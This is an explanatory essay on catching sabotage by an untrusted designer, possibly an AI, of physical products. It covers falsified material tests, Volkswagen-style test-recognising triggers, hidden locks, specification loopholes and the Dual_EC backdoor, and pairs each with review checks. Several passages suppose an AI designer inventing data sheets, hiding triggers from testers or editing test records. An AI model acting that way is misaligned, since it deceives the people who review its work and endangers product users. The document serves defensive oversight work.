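A designer with no influence over purchasing can only specify an unsuitable material, which incoming inspection would accept as long as it matched the order. Suppose the ventilation unit will hang near the sea and the designer switches the bracket to a stronger aluminium alloy, which begins to deform permanently at about 500 MPa. The change looks like an improvement because it raises the safety factor from 2.4 to 4.4. But some of the strongest aluminium alloys can crack in salty air under a steady pull, such as that from a tightened bolt. The supplier ships the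 right alloy with an accurate certificate, and the bracket passes its vibration test in a dry laboratory.

### What a quick check measures

An inspector can measure a part's dimensions, composition and hardness in minutes, and the part remains usable. Hardness also gives an estimate of strength. For many steels, the tensile strength in megapascals is roughly 3.4 times the Brinell hardness, so a reading of 300 suggests about 1,000 MPa. Tests of other properties take longer and use up samples.

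| Property | Usual test | Typical time | Destroys a sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Gauge or scanner | Minutes | No |
| Composition | X-ray instrument | Minutes | No |
| Hardness | Press a small ball or point into the surface | Minutes | No, but leaves a dent |
| Tensile strength | Stretch a sample until it breaks | Hours, with preparation | Yes |
| Toughness | Break a notched or cracked sample at the service temperature | Hours to days | Yes |
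| Fatigue strength | Load many samples repeatedly | Days to months | Yes |
| Corrosion and ageing | Expose samples to salt, heat or moisture | Weeks to years | Usually |

Two metal samples can match on every quick measurement and still differ on slower ones. A composition test identifies the elements in a metal, but not how they are arranged. Some alloy steels become brittle if they cool too slowly after heat treatment, because impurities collect at the boundaries between crystals, yet their overall composition and hardness hardly change. Small pores inside a casting can also greatly shorten its fatigue life without affecting its measured composition or hardness.

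*Toughness* is a material's resistance to the spread of a crack. If *R* is the toughness and *S* the stress, a part breaks when a crack reaches a length of roughly

*c* = (*R*/*S*)² / π.

At a stress of 400 MPa, a steel with a toughness of 100 MPa√m can tolerate a crack about 20 mm long. A steel with half that toughness can tolerate a crack of only about 5 mm, even if its strength and hardness are the same. Many steels also lose toughness in the cold, so one that passes a test at room temperature may crack in icy water.

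### Falsified aluminium tests and the Taurus XL

The best-documented frauds over material properties involve suppliers' paperwork. Sapa Profiles, an Oregon company, made aluminium extrusions, which are long shapes produced by pushing metal through a die. Its certificates reported the metal's strength and *elongation*, which is how far a sample stretches before it breaks.

In a statement of facts attached to a legal agreement, Sapa's parent company admitted that employees had altered failing test results in two overlapping schemes (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019). From about 1996 to 2006, a plant manager and other employees altered about 2,019 results by hand, for example by changing a 1 to a 7. From about 2003 to 2015, the testing laboratory's supervisor, Dennis Balius, and his technicians changed at least 4,126 more in the company's computers. They wanted to avoid scrapping metal and to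 earn bonuses tied partly to production. The company made about $1.8 million in profit on the affected orders.

Using an outside laboratory didn't prevent the fraud. In May 2002 one laboratory reported that all four samples from the plant had failed. The laboratory sent its reports to the plant, where employees changed an elongation figure from 5 to 8 and whited out another failing result. The plant then issued its own certificates to the customers, who never needed to see the laboratory's original reports. Metal from this batch reached the US Missile Defense Agency.

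Some employees objected. One reported the handwritten changes to Balius and later to a quality manager, who answered that new software would soon make such changes impossible. Balius's laboratory then altered results in the new software. In July 2014 a technician told the main plant's manager in writing about instructions to fake tests, but the practice continued.

NASA's inspector general subpoenaed the company in April 2013. The company first handed over black-and-white scans, which hid most of the evidence. When investigators asked for the original forms in 2014, the company's lawyers saw corrections in different-coloured ink. The plant manager was colour-blind. The computer alterations continued during the internal investigation, and the company's lawyers and quality staff discovered them only in the summer of 2015.

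NASA had become interested in the aluminium after losing two satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in February 2009 and Glory in March 2011. Both flew on Taurus XL rockets built by Orbital Sciences. On each flight the *fairing*, the shell that protects the satellite during launch, failed to separate, and its extra mass kept the rocket from reaching orbit. *Frangible joints* hold the fairing together and contain aluminium extrusions that a small explosive charge should break on command.

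Neither accident board found a root cause, partly because they had no wreckage to examine. Obenschain (2013), who chaired the board for the 2009 loss, recalls in *Anatomy* that his team narrowed 133 possible factors to four. One was that the joint at the base of the fairing had not fully broken. They could not rule this out because Orbital had incomplete information about the aluminium, so the board recommended using only metal traceable to properly tested batches.

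On Glory, an added pressure sensor confirmed that the base joint had opened. According to NASA's *Overview of the Glory Mishap Investigation Results for Public Release*, the evidence suggested that a joint along the side of the fairing had failed to break near the nose. The board mainly suspected that the rubber part holding the explosive had slumped under acceleration and vibration. It also criticised Orbital's loose control over variation in materials and dimensions.

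In April 2019, NASA announced that Sapa's faulty aluminium was the technical root cause of both failures, which had cost more than $700 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* notes that Sapa disputes this and that nobody has determined liability for the launches.

The evidence that Sapa falsified results is therefore much stronger than the public evidence that its metal caused the losses. NASA's own tests showed that metal from a 2007 order failed although its certificate reported a pass, but nobody could recover the original data to learn whether Balius's laboratory had altered them. It is also unclear why metal below a minimum strength or elongation would be harder to break. The joint's behaviour depends on several properties at once. Gorfain explored this relationship by computer simulation in *Prediction of Frangible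 Joint Dynamic Fracture and Shock Output Characteristics*.

The falsification in the Sapa fraud happened at the supplier, so the case doesn't show how well engineers catch a designer's bad choice of alloy. An AI designer could do something similar only if it had access to the supplier's test records.

### Falsified toughness tests at Bradken

Elaine Thomas was director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that supplied steel castings for US Navy submarine hulls. KNKX (2022) reported that from 1985 to 2017 she falsified strength and toughness results for about half the steel the foundry produced for the Navy. The tests were meant to show that the steel would survive a collision or certain wartime conditions. The Maritime Executive's *Metallurgist Sentenced to 2.5 Years for Faking Submarine Steel Tests* singles out a test of resistance to cracking in extreme cold.

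The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) states that many of the castings had failed their laboratory tests. The department's announcement of the company's settlement reports more than 200 affected productions of steel, and Kent Reporter's *Auburn woman pleads guilty to defrauding U.S. government* gives 240, citing court documents. The fraud continued for nine years after Bradken bought the foundry in 2008. In May 2017, a laboratory employee noticed that somebody had altered Thomas's test cards and that her records were inconsistent. There is no evidence that Bradken's management knew about the fraud before then.

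Thomas pleaded guilty, and in February 2022 a judge sentenced her to two and a half years in prison and a $50,000 fine. By then the Navy had spent $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts and the risk to its submarines, according to Fox News.

The Navy had asked for suitable steel and the right test, and the test caught steel that was not good enough, but the results were falsely reported. The case is still relevant to an untrusted designer because a hull may never undergo the kind of collision that the toughness test represents, so steel that isn't tough enough can go unnoticed for decades. If a designer specified a steel that was too brittle, or left the cold test out of the purchase order, the flaw could stay hidden just as long without anyone forging a result.

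### Forged papers for aircraft engine parts

AOG Technics, a British parts trader, falsified the history of parts rather than their test results. It sold more than 60,000 aircraft engine parts between January 2019 and July 2023, most of them for the CFM56, the most widely used commercial aircraft engine. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* reports that the director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, used his home computer to alter genuine release certificates, which certify a part's airworthiness. He also invented employees to sign the company's emails and documents.

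The fraud ended after an airline asked the engine manufacturer Safran whether a part was authentic. Safran recognised the certificate as a fake, and aviation authorities in Britain, the United States and Europe issued alerts. The parts had sold for £6.9 million, but grounded aircraft and other consequences cost the industry an estimated £39.3 million. Zamora pleaded guilty in December 2025, and on 23 February 2026 a judge at Southwark Crown Court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. He also received an eight-year ban on serving as a company director and faces confiscation proceedings, according to Fox News' *Man sentenced for selling fake airplane parts for popular engine*.

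Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* describes thousands of the parts as second-hand with forged papers, although Fox News calls them fake. The forgeries made the parts' airworthiness uncertain but did not prove that the parts were bad. A second-hand part can have the right alloy, hardness and dimensions and still have used up much of its fatigue life, so the record of its earlier use matters as much as any quick measurement.

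The three frauds lasted for very different lengths of time.

| | Sapa Profiles | Bradken | AOG Technics |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Strength and elongation | Strength and toughness | Origin and status of parts |
| Scale | At least 6,145 test results | More than 200 productions of steel | More than 60,000 parts |
| Time before exposure | About 18 years for handwritten changes, 13 for computer changes | 32 years | About 4½ years |
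| What exposed it | Coloured ink on original forms, then an internal check | An employee who noticed altered test cards | An airline's question to the manufacturer |

Routine testing of delivered material exposed none of these frauds. The durations cover only discovered frauds, so they don't show how long a false certificate usually goes undetected.

The way AOG's customers learned the truth is also useful for checking AI designers, which can support a poor choice of material with an invented data sheet or test report. A reviewer should get the document directly from the organisation that supposedly issued it, using contact details that the designer did not supply.

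### Takata's airbag propellant

Takata's airbag inflators are closer to a case of a designer choosing a bad material. An inflator burns a solid propellant to fill the airbag within a few hundredths of a second. Takata used ammonium nitrate, which cost less than the alternatives. New inflators generally worked, but over the years moisture and repeated temperature changes damaged the pressed propellant, so it burned too fast. The pressure could then burst the metal housing and throw fragments at the people in the car. Old inflators in hot, humid regions were the most dangerous.

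A composition check on delivery would have found the propellant Takata had specified, and a new inflator would usually have passed a test firing. Testing one model also gave limited information about the others. According to an expert report for NHTSA, the inflators came in several families, and their variants had different propellant charges to meet each carmaker's needs. The expert was assessing General Motors' petition, which argued that the defect was inconsequential to safety in some of its vehicles. NHTSA rejected the petition in 2020.

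Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 for giving carmakers false test data. Its choice of propellant doesn't suggest sabotage, since companies ordinarily choose cheaper materials to save money. An adversarial designer could give the same reason, and a reviewer who looked only at the material's cost and its performance when new would probably accept that reason.

### Checking the metal and the records

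Independent testing protects best against a dishonest supplier when the buyer controls the sample from start to finish. The buyer's inspector should cut samples from the delivered metal, mark them with the batch number and send some to a laboratory that the buyer pays. The laboratory should report directly to the buyer. Sapa's employees could alter outside laboratories' results only because they received them first. An announced visit to the supplier's laboratory protects the buyer much less. Balius had his technicians run the testing machine faster than the standard allowed and slow it down before audits and customers' visits.

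The buyer should also keep some of the samples in sealed storage. NASA could still test metal from Sapa's 2007 order after the original test data became unrecoverable.

Automated equipment makes records harder to change. Hydro, Sapa's owner, reports that its North American operations spent more than $11 million on machines that automate tensile testing to prevent manual alterations. The machines probably stop a technician from retyping a number, but somebody can still choose an unrepresentative sample, and whoever administers the software may still be able to edit its database. The buyer should therefore not give a designing AI permission to change test records, even to correct typing errors, since Balius's written instructions for altering results began as a procedure for correcting such errors.

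To catch a designer's bad choice of alloy, engineers need to list the ways the part could fail in service and pick a test for each. For the seaside bracket, the list would include fatigue, corrosion and cracking under steady load in salty air. Similarly, the Glory board recommended that Orbital carry out an extensive failure analysis of the frangible joint, then design tests around the results and the conditions of flight. The board believed this could address every joint failure it had identified.

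A *proof test*, which briefly loads a part above its working stress, can give some protection even if the toughness on the certificate is false. In the crack formula, the tolerable crack length is inversely proportional to the square of the stress. If a part survives 1.5 times its working stress, any crack in it is therefore at most 44% as long as one that would break it in service, whatever the part's toughness. NASA's *Fracture Control 101* warns that analysis can only sometimes show that a proof test would reveal a critical defect. The part must be as cold in the test as in service, and a crack can still grow afterwards, as it did on the Comet.

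Engineers can speed up a material's ageing by heating or dampening samples, but this has the same weakness as an accelerated vibration test. It is safer to also test items that have spent years in use. The US Navy does this with devices such as the small explosive charges in ejection seats. NAVSEA's *CAD/PAD Ordnance Assessment* (2018) describes how the Navy's programme checks for ageing trends and environmental damage and uses the findings to set service lives. A carmaker could have applied the same method to inflators from hot, humid regions.

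An *approved-material list* helps a company spot an unusual choice before anybody buys the metal. Each entry should name the alloy, its heat treatment and the conditions in which the company has evidence that it lasts. A list of names alone is too permissive, because a material that is safe in one use can be dangerous in another, as happened with combustible cladding on tall buildings. Somebody other than the designer has to maintain the list.

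The designer should have to give a written reason for each departure from the list, and a materials engineer should approve or reject it. For the seaside bracket, the designer would have to explain how the new alloy behaves in salt, under repeated loads and under a steady pull, not just say that it is stronger, and support this with test data that the engineer can obtain independently. The engineer should also compare the parts list with the strength and fatigue calculations, since a designer could take the strength from one alloy and the price from another.

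## Hidden trigger conditions

A flaw with a trigger may have no measurable effect until the trigger condition occurs, whereas the right laboratory test can reveal an unsuitable alloy on delivery. Any product with software, a clock or a sensor can contain a trigger, not just chips. That includes the ventilation unit if it has a small electronic controller that starts the motor and sets its speed, as many modern fans do.

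### What a trigger can depend on

| The trigger depends on | Examples | Why nominal testing can miss it | Check to start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time or wear | A date, or a total of running hours | The tests end too soon | Set clocks and counters forward, and run some units ahead of customers' units |
| Environment | Temperature, air pressure or location | A laboratory reproduces only a few environments | Tests over the whole permitted range and at real sites |
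| A combination of operating states | Low speed, a warm motor and a recent restart together | Test plans often vary one thing at a time | Randomly chosen combinations, and a reading of the control logic |
| An outside signal | A radio message or a maintenance command | Nobody sends the signal during the tests | A list of every command the product accepts, or no receiver at all |
| Recognition of a test | Signs that the product is on a test rig | The flaw is inactive whenever a standard test is running | Measurements in ordinary use |

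Many products without deliberate flaws also fail only in rare conditions. A bracket might shake violently at the one motor speed that matches its natural frequency. Takata's airbag inflators became dangerous after years of heat and moisture. Neither product contains anything that detects the condition, because the vibration or moisture does the damage directly. An engineer could stop a fault with a built-in trigger by removing the part that senses the condition, but would have to change the bracket's stiffness or mass to stop it from shaking.

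American emissions rules call a feature of this kind an "auxiliary emission control device", which the California Air Resources Board's *Appendix B* defines as any element of a car's design that senses temperature, speed, gear or another parameter to switch, adjust or delay the emissions controls. Many legitimate features fit this definition, such as one that protects a cold engine. The fan's controller might likewise stop the motor when it overheats. A built-in condition therefore doesn't prove sabotage, but somebody had to write it, so a reviewer can reasonably ask what it is for.

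### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Suppose a flaw appears with probability *p* in each test and the tests are independent. The chance that *n* tests in a row are clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the fan fails to start once in 10,000 attempts, a laboratory that starts it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To find how many tests would cut that chance to 5%, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

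*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

For one failure in 10,000, this comes to about 30,000 tests.

| How often the flaw appears | Clean tests needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | Chance that 1,000 tests are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 99.9% |

At one start every five minutes, 30,000 starts would take one fan 104 days, or ten fans less than two weeks. That trial would be practical for a company and worth running, because if customers had 10,000 fans that each started once a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would stop about one fan every day. But a flaw that appears once in 100,000 starts would still go undetected in about 74% of such trials.

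The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match those in service. Suppose the controller has a flaw that acts only below −15 °C, and the laboratory makes all 30,000 starts at 20 °C. At that temperature *p* is zero, so the flaw wouldn't appear however many starts the laboratory made, and the clean result gives no information about starts below −15 °C. The specification allows the unit to run at −20 °C, so customers could trigger the flaw in normal use.

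Combinations of conditions are harder to test. If a trigger needs three independent conditions and each is present in 5% of starts, all three coincide about once in 8,000 starts. An engineer who varies one condition at a time may never produce them together. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. A controller with ten inputs and ten settings for each has 10 billion combinations, which would take 317 years to test at one per second. A couple of hundred well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of settings, but they would miss most triggers that need three particular settings at once.

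### The limits of life testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to systems such as aircraft controls. They note that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and failures look random only because inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order. Designers of life-critical systems typically aim for a probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours.

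In *life testing*, engineers run copies of a system under actual operating conditions and record when they fail. If the chance of failure in a ten-hour mission is 10⁻⁹, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce one failure on average, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

Developers who fix each bug they find and project the falling failure rate forward can still need impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the developers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs rarely. A system with one input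 a day could reach the target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second, but Butler and Finelli consider this optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input.

Their conclusion concerns extreme reliability, and a fan doesn't have to be nearly that reliable. If the company wants no more than one failure in 100,000 hours, it needs about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which would take 125 days with 100 units running at once. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with Littlewood's claim, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

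Deliberate triggers are a problem for testing even when the required reliability is modest. Butler and Finelli's main calculations assume that the probability of failure per input stays constant. They note that if it changes with time, even more tests are needed, because testers have to put the system into the state it would be in at each moment of the mission. A date trigger is an extreme case, since the probability of failure is zero until the date arrives and may be close to one afterwards. Testing for 125 days without a failure therefore provides no evidence about whether the system will fail in its third year.

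### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented example of a product that detected when it was being tested. American regulators limit a car's emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases. For certification, a laboratory measures these emissions while the car follows a set pattern of speeds on rollers. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

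Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the violation notice, which lists inputs the software used to recognise a test, including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A modern car has ordinary reasons to measure all of these, so the evidence was in how the software used them, and a list of sensors alone would have given a reviewer no cause for suspicion. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen disclosed a second *calibration*, or set of engine-control settings, intended to run only during certification tests.

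Road measurements led to the discovery. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel vehicles on five routes in California. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, also tested two of the vehicles in its laboratory.

| Vehicle | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
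|---|---|---|
| A | Below the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Below the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not among the two tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly roads |

Thompson and colleagues had checked all three vehicles for fault codes and found none. The laboratory test included a cold start, which usually raises NOx emissions, and the road tests did not, so this difference should have made emissions lower on the road. Driving conditions did affect the results. Vehicle B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km but met it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Vehicle C's results look more like an ordinary weakness under heavy load than test recognition, though emissions figures alone aren't enough to confirm that.

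The study covered only three vehicles, and its measurements could not show why two of them behaved so differently in the laboratory. Both were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). State and federal regulators investigated further and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained "defeat devices" (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*).

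This admission covered cars with 2.0-litre engines. On 2 November, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using a similar device in 3.0-litre models from 2014 to 2016. Seventeen days later, company officials told the agency that all Volkswagen's American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had one. A company that rechecks a designer's other work should therefore include earlier models.

The road tests were cheap. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project award at about $69,387. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. But the first affected cars had gone on sale in 2008, about six years before the study appeared. More laboratory tests of the same cars would have kept producing clean results.

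### The Newag trains

Some Impuls regional trains, made by the Polish manufacturer Newag, would not start after an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), serviced them. RAILTARGET reports that another Impuls stopped when SPS coupled it to one of the stranded trains to tow it away, and that a similar fault occurred at a workshop in Szczecin. The operator, Lower Silesian Railway, had to change its timetable because more than half of the trains were out of service. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of production documentation did not mention one. SPS, which faced contractual penalties for every day of delay, hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

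The researchers say they found software that locked some of the trains under particular conditions. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) describes two of these conditions. One was how many days a train had stood idle, and the other was its position, which the software compared with the locations of independent workshops. If this account is right, neither condition was likely to arise during a new train's acceptance tests or daily passenger service.

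Newag denies programming its trains to fail in other companies' workshops. SPS had a financial interest in the researchers' findings, and Newag has one in rejecting them. An idle-time lock could be innocent, because a train that has stood for weeks may need an inspection, though the manual should mention such a lock. A lock tied to competitors' workshops is harder to justify on safety grounds. The missing documentation supports the researchers' account, but it doesn't establish who added the code or why.

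Newag has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two courts. It is seeking more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk on claims that include harm to its reputation. It also argues that outsiders who interfere with train software could endanger passengers. Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the Warsaw case opened on 28 August 2024 and that Newag has conceded that Dragon Sector did not modify the trains' software. That concession makes it hard to blame the researchers for the locks. When the case began, SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and for damages over the trains' downtime, according to Krechetov and Savenkova's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*.

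Prosecutors in Kraków are investigating whether somebody installed the locking software without authority and caused the trains' buyers a loss. They had charged nobody by June 2024, according to RMF24's *Unieruchomienie pociągów Newagu. Prokuratura bada sprawę*. In the same report, a rail consultant said that Newag had warned two Polish security services about possible interference with its control systems in April 2023, months before the story reached the press. Poland's competition authority has also opened an inquiry. In March 2026, Spider's Web described both civil suits as ongoing and reported no judgment in either, so it remains unresolved who installed the locks.

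### Checks for hidden triggers

The road tests in California didn't need a trusted reference because they compared each car's results on the road with its own results in the laboratory. A company can do the same with the ventilation unit by measuring fan speed, power use and temperature in the laboratory, then fitting sensors to the same units in customers' buildings. If a fan performs differently in the two places and the weather or the load doesn't explain it, the company should investigate. The sensors should not rely on the fan's own controller, since a faulty or rigged controller could report a normal speed regardless of the fan's actual speed.

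Laboratory tests are more useful when the designer can't predict them. The buyer's engineers should choose some of the test conditions after the design is final and keep them secret from the designer, whether human or AI. If a flaw acts in 1% of the conditions a product may meet, testing about 300 conditions picked at random gives a 95% chance of finding it. After the Volkswagen case, EPA announced that it was adding evaluations designed to look for defeat devices (reproduced in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015).

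To look for triggers that depend on running hours, the company can keep several units from the first production batch running day and night. They accumulate hours three times as fast as a customer's unit that runs eight hours a day, so they should reach such a trigger first. Continuous running doesn't make a calendar date arrive sooner, so to look for date triggers, engineers can set the controller's clock forward through the ten-year life and watch what the fan does.

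Testing is impractical for finding some outside signals. A 32-bit code, for example, has about 4.3 billion possible values, and trying one a second would take 136 years. Reading the control logic is better. A reviewer can start from each output, such as the speed of a fan's motor, and list everything that can change it. The fan's list should include temperature and the user's chosen setting. If it also includes the date, the designer should have to name the requirement that calls for it. The reviewer also needs to confirm that the software in the product matches the version under review.

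If nobody can justify an input, the company should remove it. A fan that only responds to room temperature doesn't need a radio receiver, a position sensor or a calendar. Without a receiver, it can't respond to a radio message. Removing the calendar doesn't rule out a timed trigger, because the controller could still count its running hours. The company should also remove unused operating modes and maintenance commands, even when they seem to have been left in by accident during development.

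Hidden triggers are easier to find in simpler designs. A controller with ten on/off inputs and no memory has 1,024 possible input combinations, which a laboratory could test in 17 minutes at one per second. Adding 32 bits of memory raises the number of combinations of inputs and stored values to about 4.4 trillion, and the same test would take around 139,000 years. An AI system can write code much faster than people can review it, so it makes sense to limit the program's size before the work starts. The fan might not need a program at all, because a mechanical thermostat could switch it on when the room gets warm, though the owner would give up features such as variable speed and fault alarms.

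## Specification loopholes

A reviewer can ask which requirement calls for each input to a fan's controller, but this check depends on the requirements being sound. A *specification loophole* exists when a design can meet all the written requirements and still defeat their purpose.

Suppose a factory orders a steel tank for compressed air and wants it to last twenty years. The specification says that the tank must hold 1 MPa, about ten times atmospheric pressure, and pass a single test at 1.5 MPa. It doesn't say how often the factory will fill and empty the tank. The stress in the wall is

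*S* = *pr*/*t*,

where *p* is the pressure, *r* the tank's radius (here 250 mm) and *t* the thickness of the wall. Suppose also that the main weld would crack after 2 million fills at a stress of 50 MPa, and that its life falls with the cube of the stress, which is typical of welded steel.

| | 5 mm wall | 3 mm wall |
|---|---|---|
| Stress at 1 MPa | 50 MPa | 83 MPa |
| Stress in the 1.5 MPa test | 75 MPa | 125 MPa |
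| Fills before the weld cracks | 2,000,000 | 432,000 |
| Life at one fill a day | over 5,000 years | over 1,000 years |
| Life at 60,000 fills a year | 33 years | 7 years |

The steel doesn't deform permanently until the stress reaches about 250 MPa, so both tanks pass the test easily. If the factory fills the tank once a day, fatigue will never matter. But if a machine empties it every two minutes during working hours, it would be filled about 60,000 times a year, and the thinner tank would crack in its eighth year. Published codes for pressure vessels cover repeated loading, so a buyer who requires compliance with a code is better protected than this factory.

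### Four kinds of loophole

| Kind | In the tank's specification | Check to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirement | No number of fills | Ask the people who will use the tank how they will use it |
| Ambiguous requirement | The tank must withstand "regular use" | Have two engineers interpret the text separately and compare |
| Test that represents service poorly | One pressure test stands in for twenty years of fills | List how the test differs from service |
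| Flaw in the specification itself | It gives 7,300 fills, one a day, when the machine will make 1.2 million | Trace every number to a measurement or another source |

Omissions are hard to notice because reviewers have no text to question. Ambiguity is easier to find, but often only after two people have acted on different readings, as with the L-bracket whose base depth could be read as 40 or 48 mm. A test can be a poor match for service conditions by accident, as the Comet's was, or because the product detects that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did.

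A designer only has to notice an omission, an ambiguity or a weak test to exploit it. Putting a wrong number into the specification requires some influence over its text, but is more powerful. If the tank's specification says 7,300 fills, an independent analyst who calculates the fatigue life correctly will approve the 3 mm wall.

### Fire tests and certificates at Grenfell Tower

The Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in a London block of flats in 2017. The cladding panels were 3 mm of polyethylene, a flammable plastic, between two 0.5 mm sheets of aluminium. The second phase of the public inquiry examined how the makers of the cladding and insulation had tested and sold their products. The inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) repeats the earlier finding that the panels were the main reason the flames spread so quickly. Plastic-foam insulation behind them also contributed.

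Manufacturers used certificates from commercial bodies to assure customers that their products met the appropriate standards. The inquiry found that these certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool" by the time of the tower's refurbishment. In April 2014 Arconic, the French manufacturer of the panels, sent its certificate to the cladding contractor to support their use on the tower. The cladding contractor passed it on to the main contractor and the architect.

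Arconic's records show that it connected test results only loosely with its products. In 1997, a laboratory tested an older panel, Reynobond 160 PE, which qualified for a British fire rating called Class 0. The laboratory stated in its report that the results applied only to the specimens tested. Grenfell Tower had a later product, Reynobond 55 PE, with a different type of polyethylene and different coatings.

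In July 2006 Arconic's UK sales representative, Colin Southgate, warned senior colleagues that the 1997 certificate did not cover the newer panel. He admitted that the company had supplied certificates for the wrong products to see whether that would keep customers happy, and worried that it was misleading the market. A colleague replied the next day that Arconic had ordered tests on two other panels. The inquiry found no sign that Arconic then arranged a test of 55 PE, although the company knew that British builders almost always bought panels with polyethylene cores.

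Claude Wehrle, an Arconic employee, later said that a good result for one of those other panels, 33 PE, had given him confidence in 55 PE, which had thicker aluminium and proportionally less plastic. The inquiry rejected this reasoning because the products were different. It also noted that Wehrle's list of relevant certifications, written two weeks after the fire, omitted both the 1997 and 2006 tests. It concluded that his reliance on the 1997 data was "simply an attempt to justify the sale of that product".

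Wehrle and two other Arconic witnesses declined to testify in person, citing a French law that restricts giving evidence in foreign proceedings. The French government thought the law did not apply. The inquiry described Arconic's evidence as materially incomplete, but it considered the company's documents clear enough for it to reach firm conclusions.

The two main insulation products were Celotex RS5000 and Kingspan K15, though the tower contained little K15. The inquiry found that the way Kingspan tested and marketed K15 "created conditions that encouraged unethical practices" in supplying insulation for tall buildings. The trade magazine Inside Housing reports that Celotex was under commercial pressure from its new parent company to find new product lines. Official guidance for tall buildings called for insulation of limited combustibility, which meant mineral or glass wool, but Celotex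 made plastic foam.

Building Design's *Product manufacturers come out fighting after Grenfell Inquiry's damning verdict* reports that the inquiry repeatedly called all three manufacturers "dishonest" and that all three defended their roles in statements. Claude Schmidt, who testified for Arconic, had argued that its panel "was not dangerous in itself" and that different countries handled its risks differently. That defence depends on buyers receiving accurate test results for the product they buy, and Southgate's email suggests some did not.

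Grenfell was only partly a loophole. The law required the external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and the inquiry found that they did not. The requirement had the right purpose, but the companies choosing the materials relied on certificates as evidence that they had met it. The manufacturers wanted to sell more products, and nothing suggests that they wanted a fire. A company with an AI designer could make the same mistake if it accepted a certificate without checking that the laboratory had tested the same product, assembled in the same way.

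### Dual_EC, a suspected flaw in a standard

Encryption depends on secret numbers that nobody can guess. A computer usually collects a small amount of true randomness, then uses an algorithm to generate many more numbers from it. Dual_EC was one such algorithm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a standard in June 2006. A NIST cryptographer has since said that it came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

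The standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points mathematicians can add together by fixed rules. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy to do but, for large numbers, practically impossible to reverse. If *s* is the generator's secret state and *x*( ) takes the first coordinate of a point, each step computes

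output = *x*(*sQ*), next state = *x*(*sP*).

Somebody who sees the output can reconstruct the point *sQ* but can't normally work out *s*. Suppose, however, that the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which gives the next state and with it every later output, including secret keys. Dual_EC discards 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities in seconds. Outsiders cannot calculate *d* from the published points, so they can't tell whether anyone has it.

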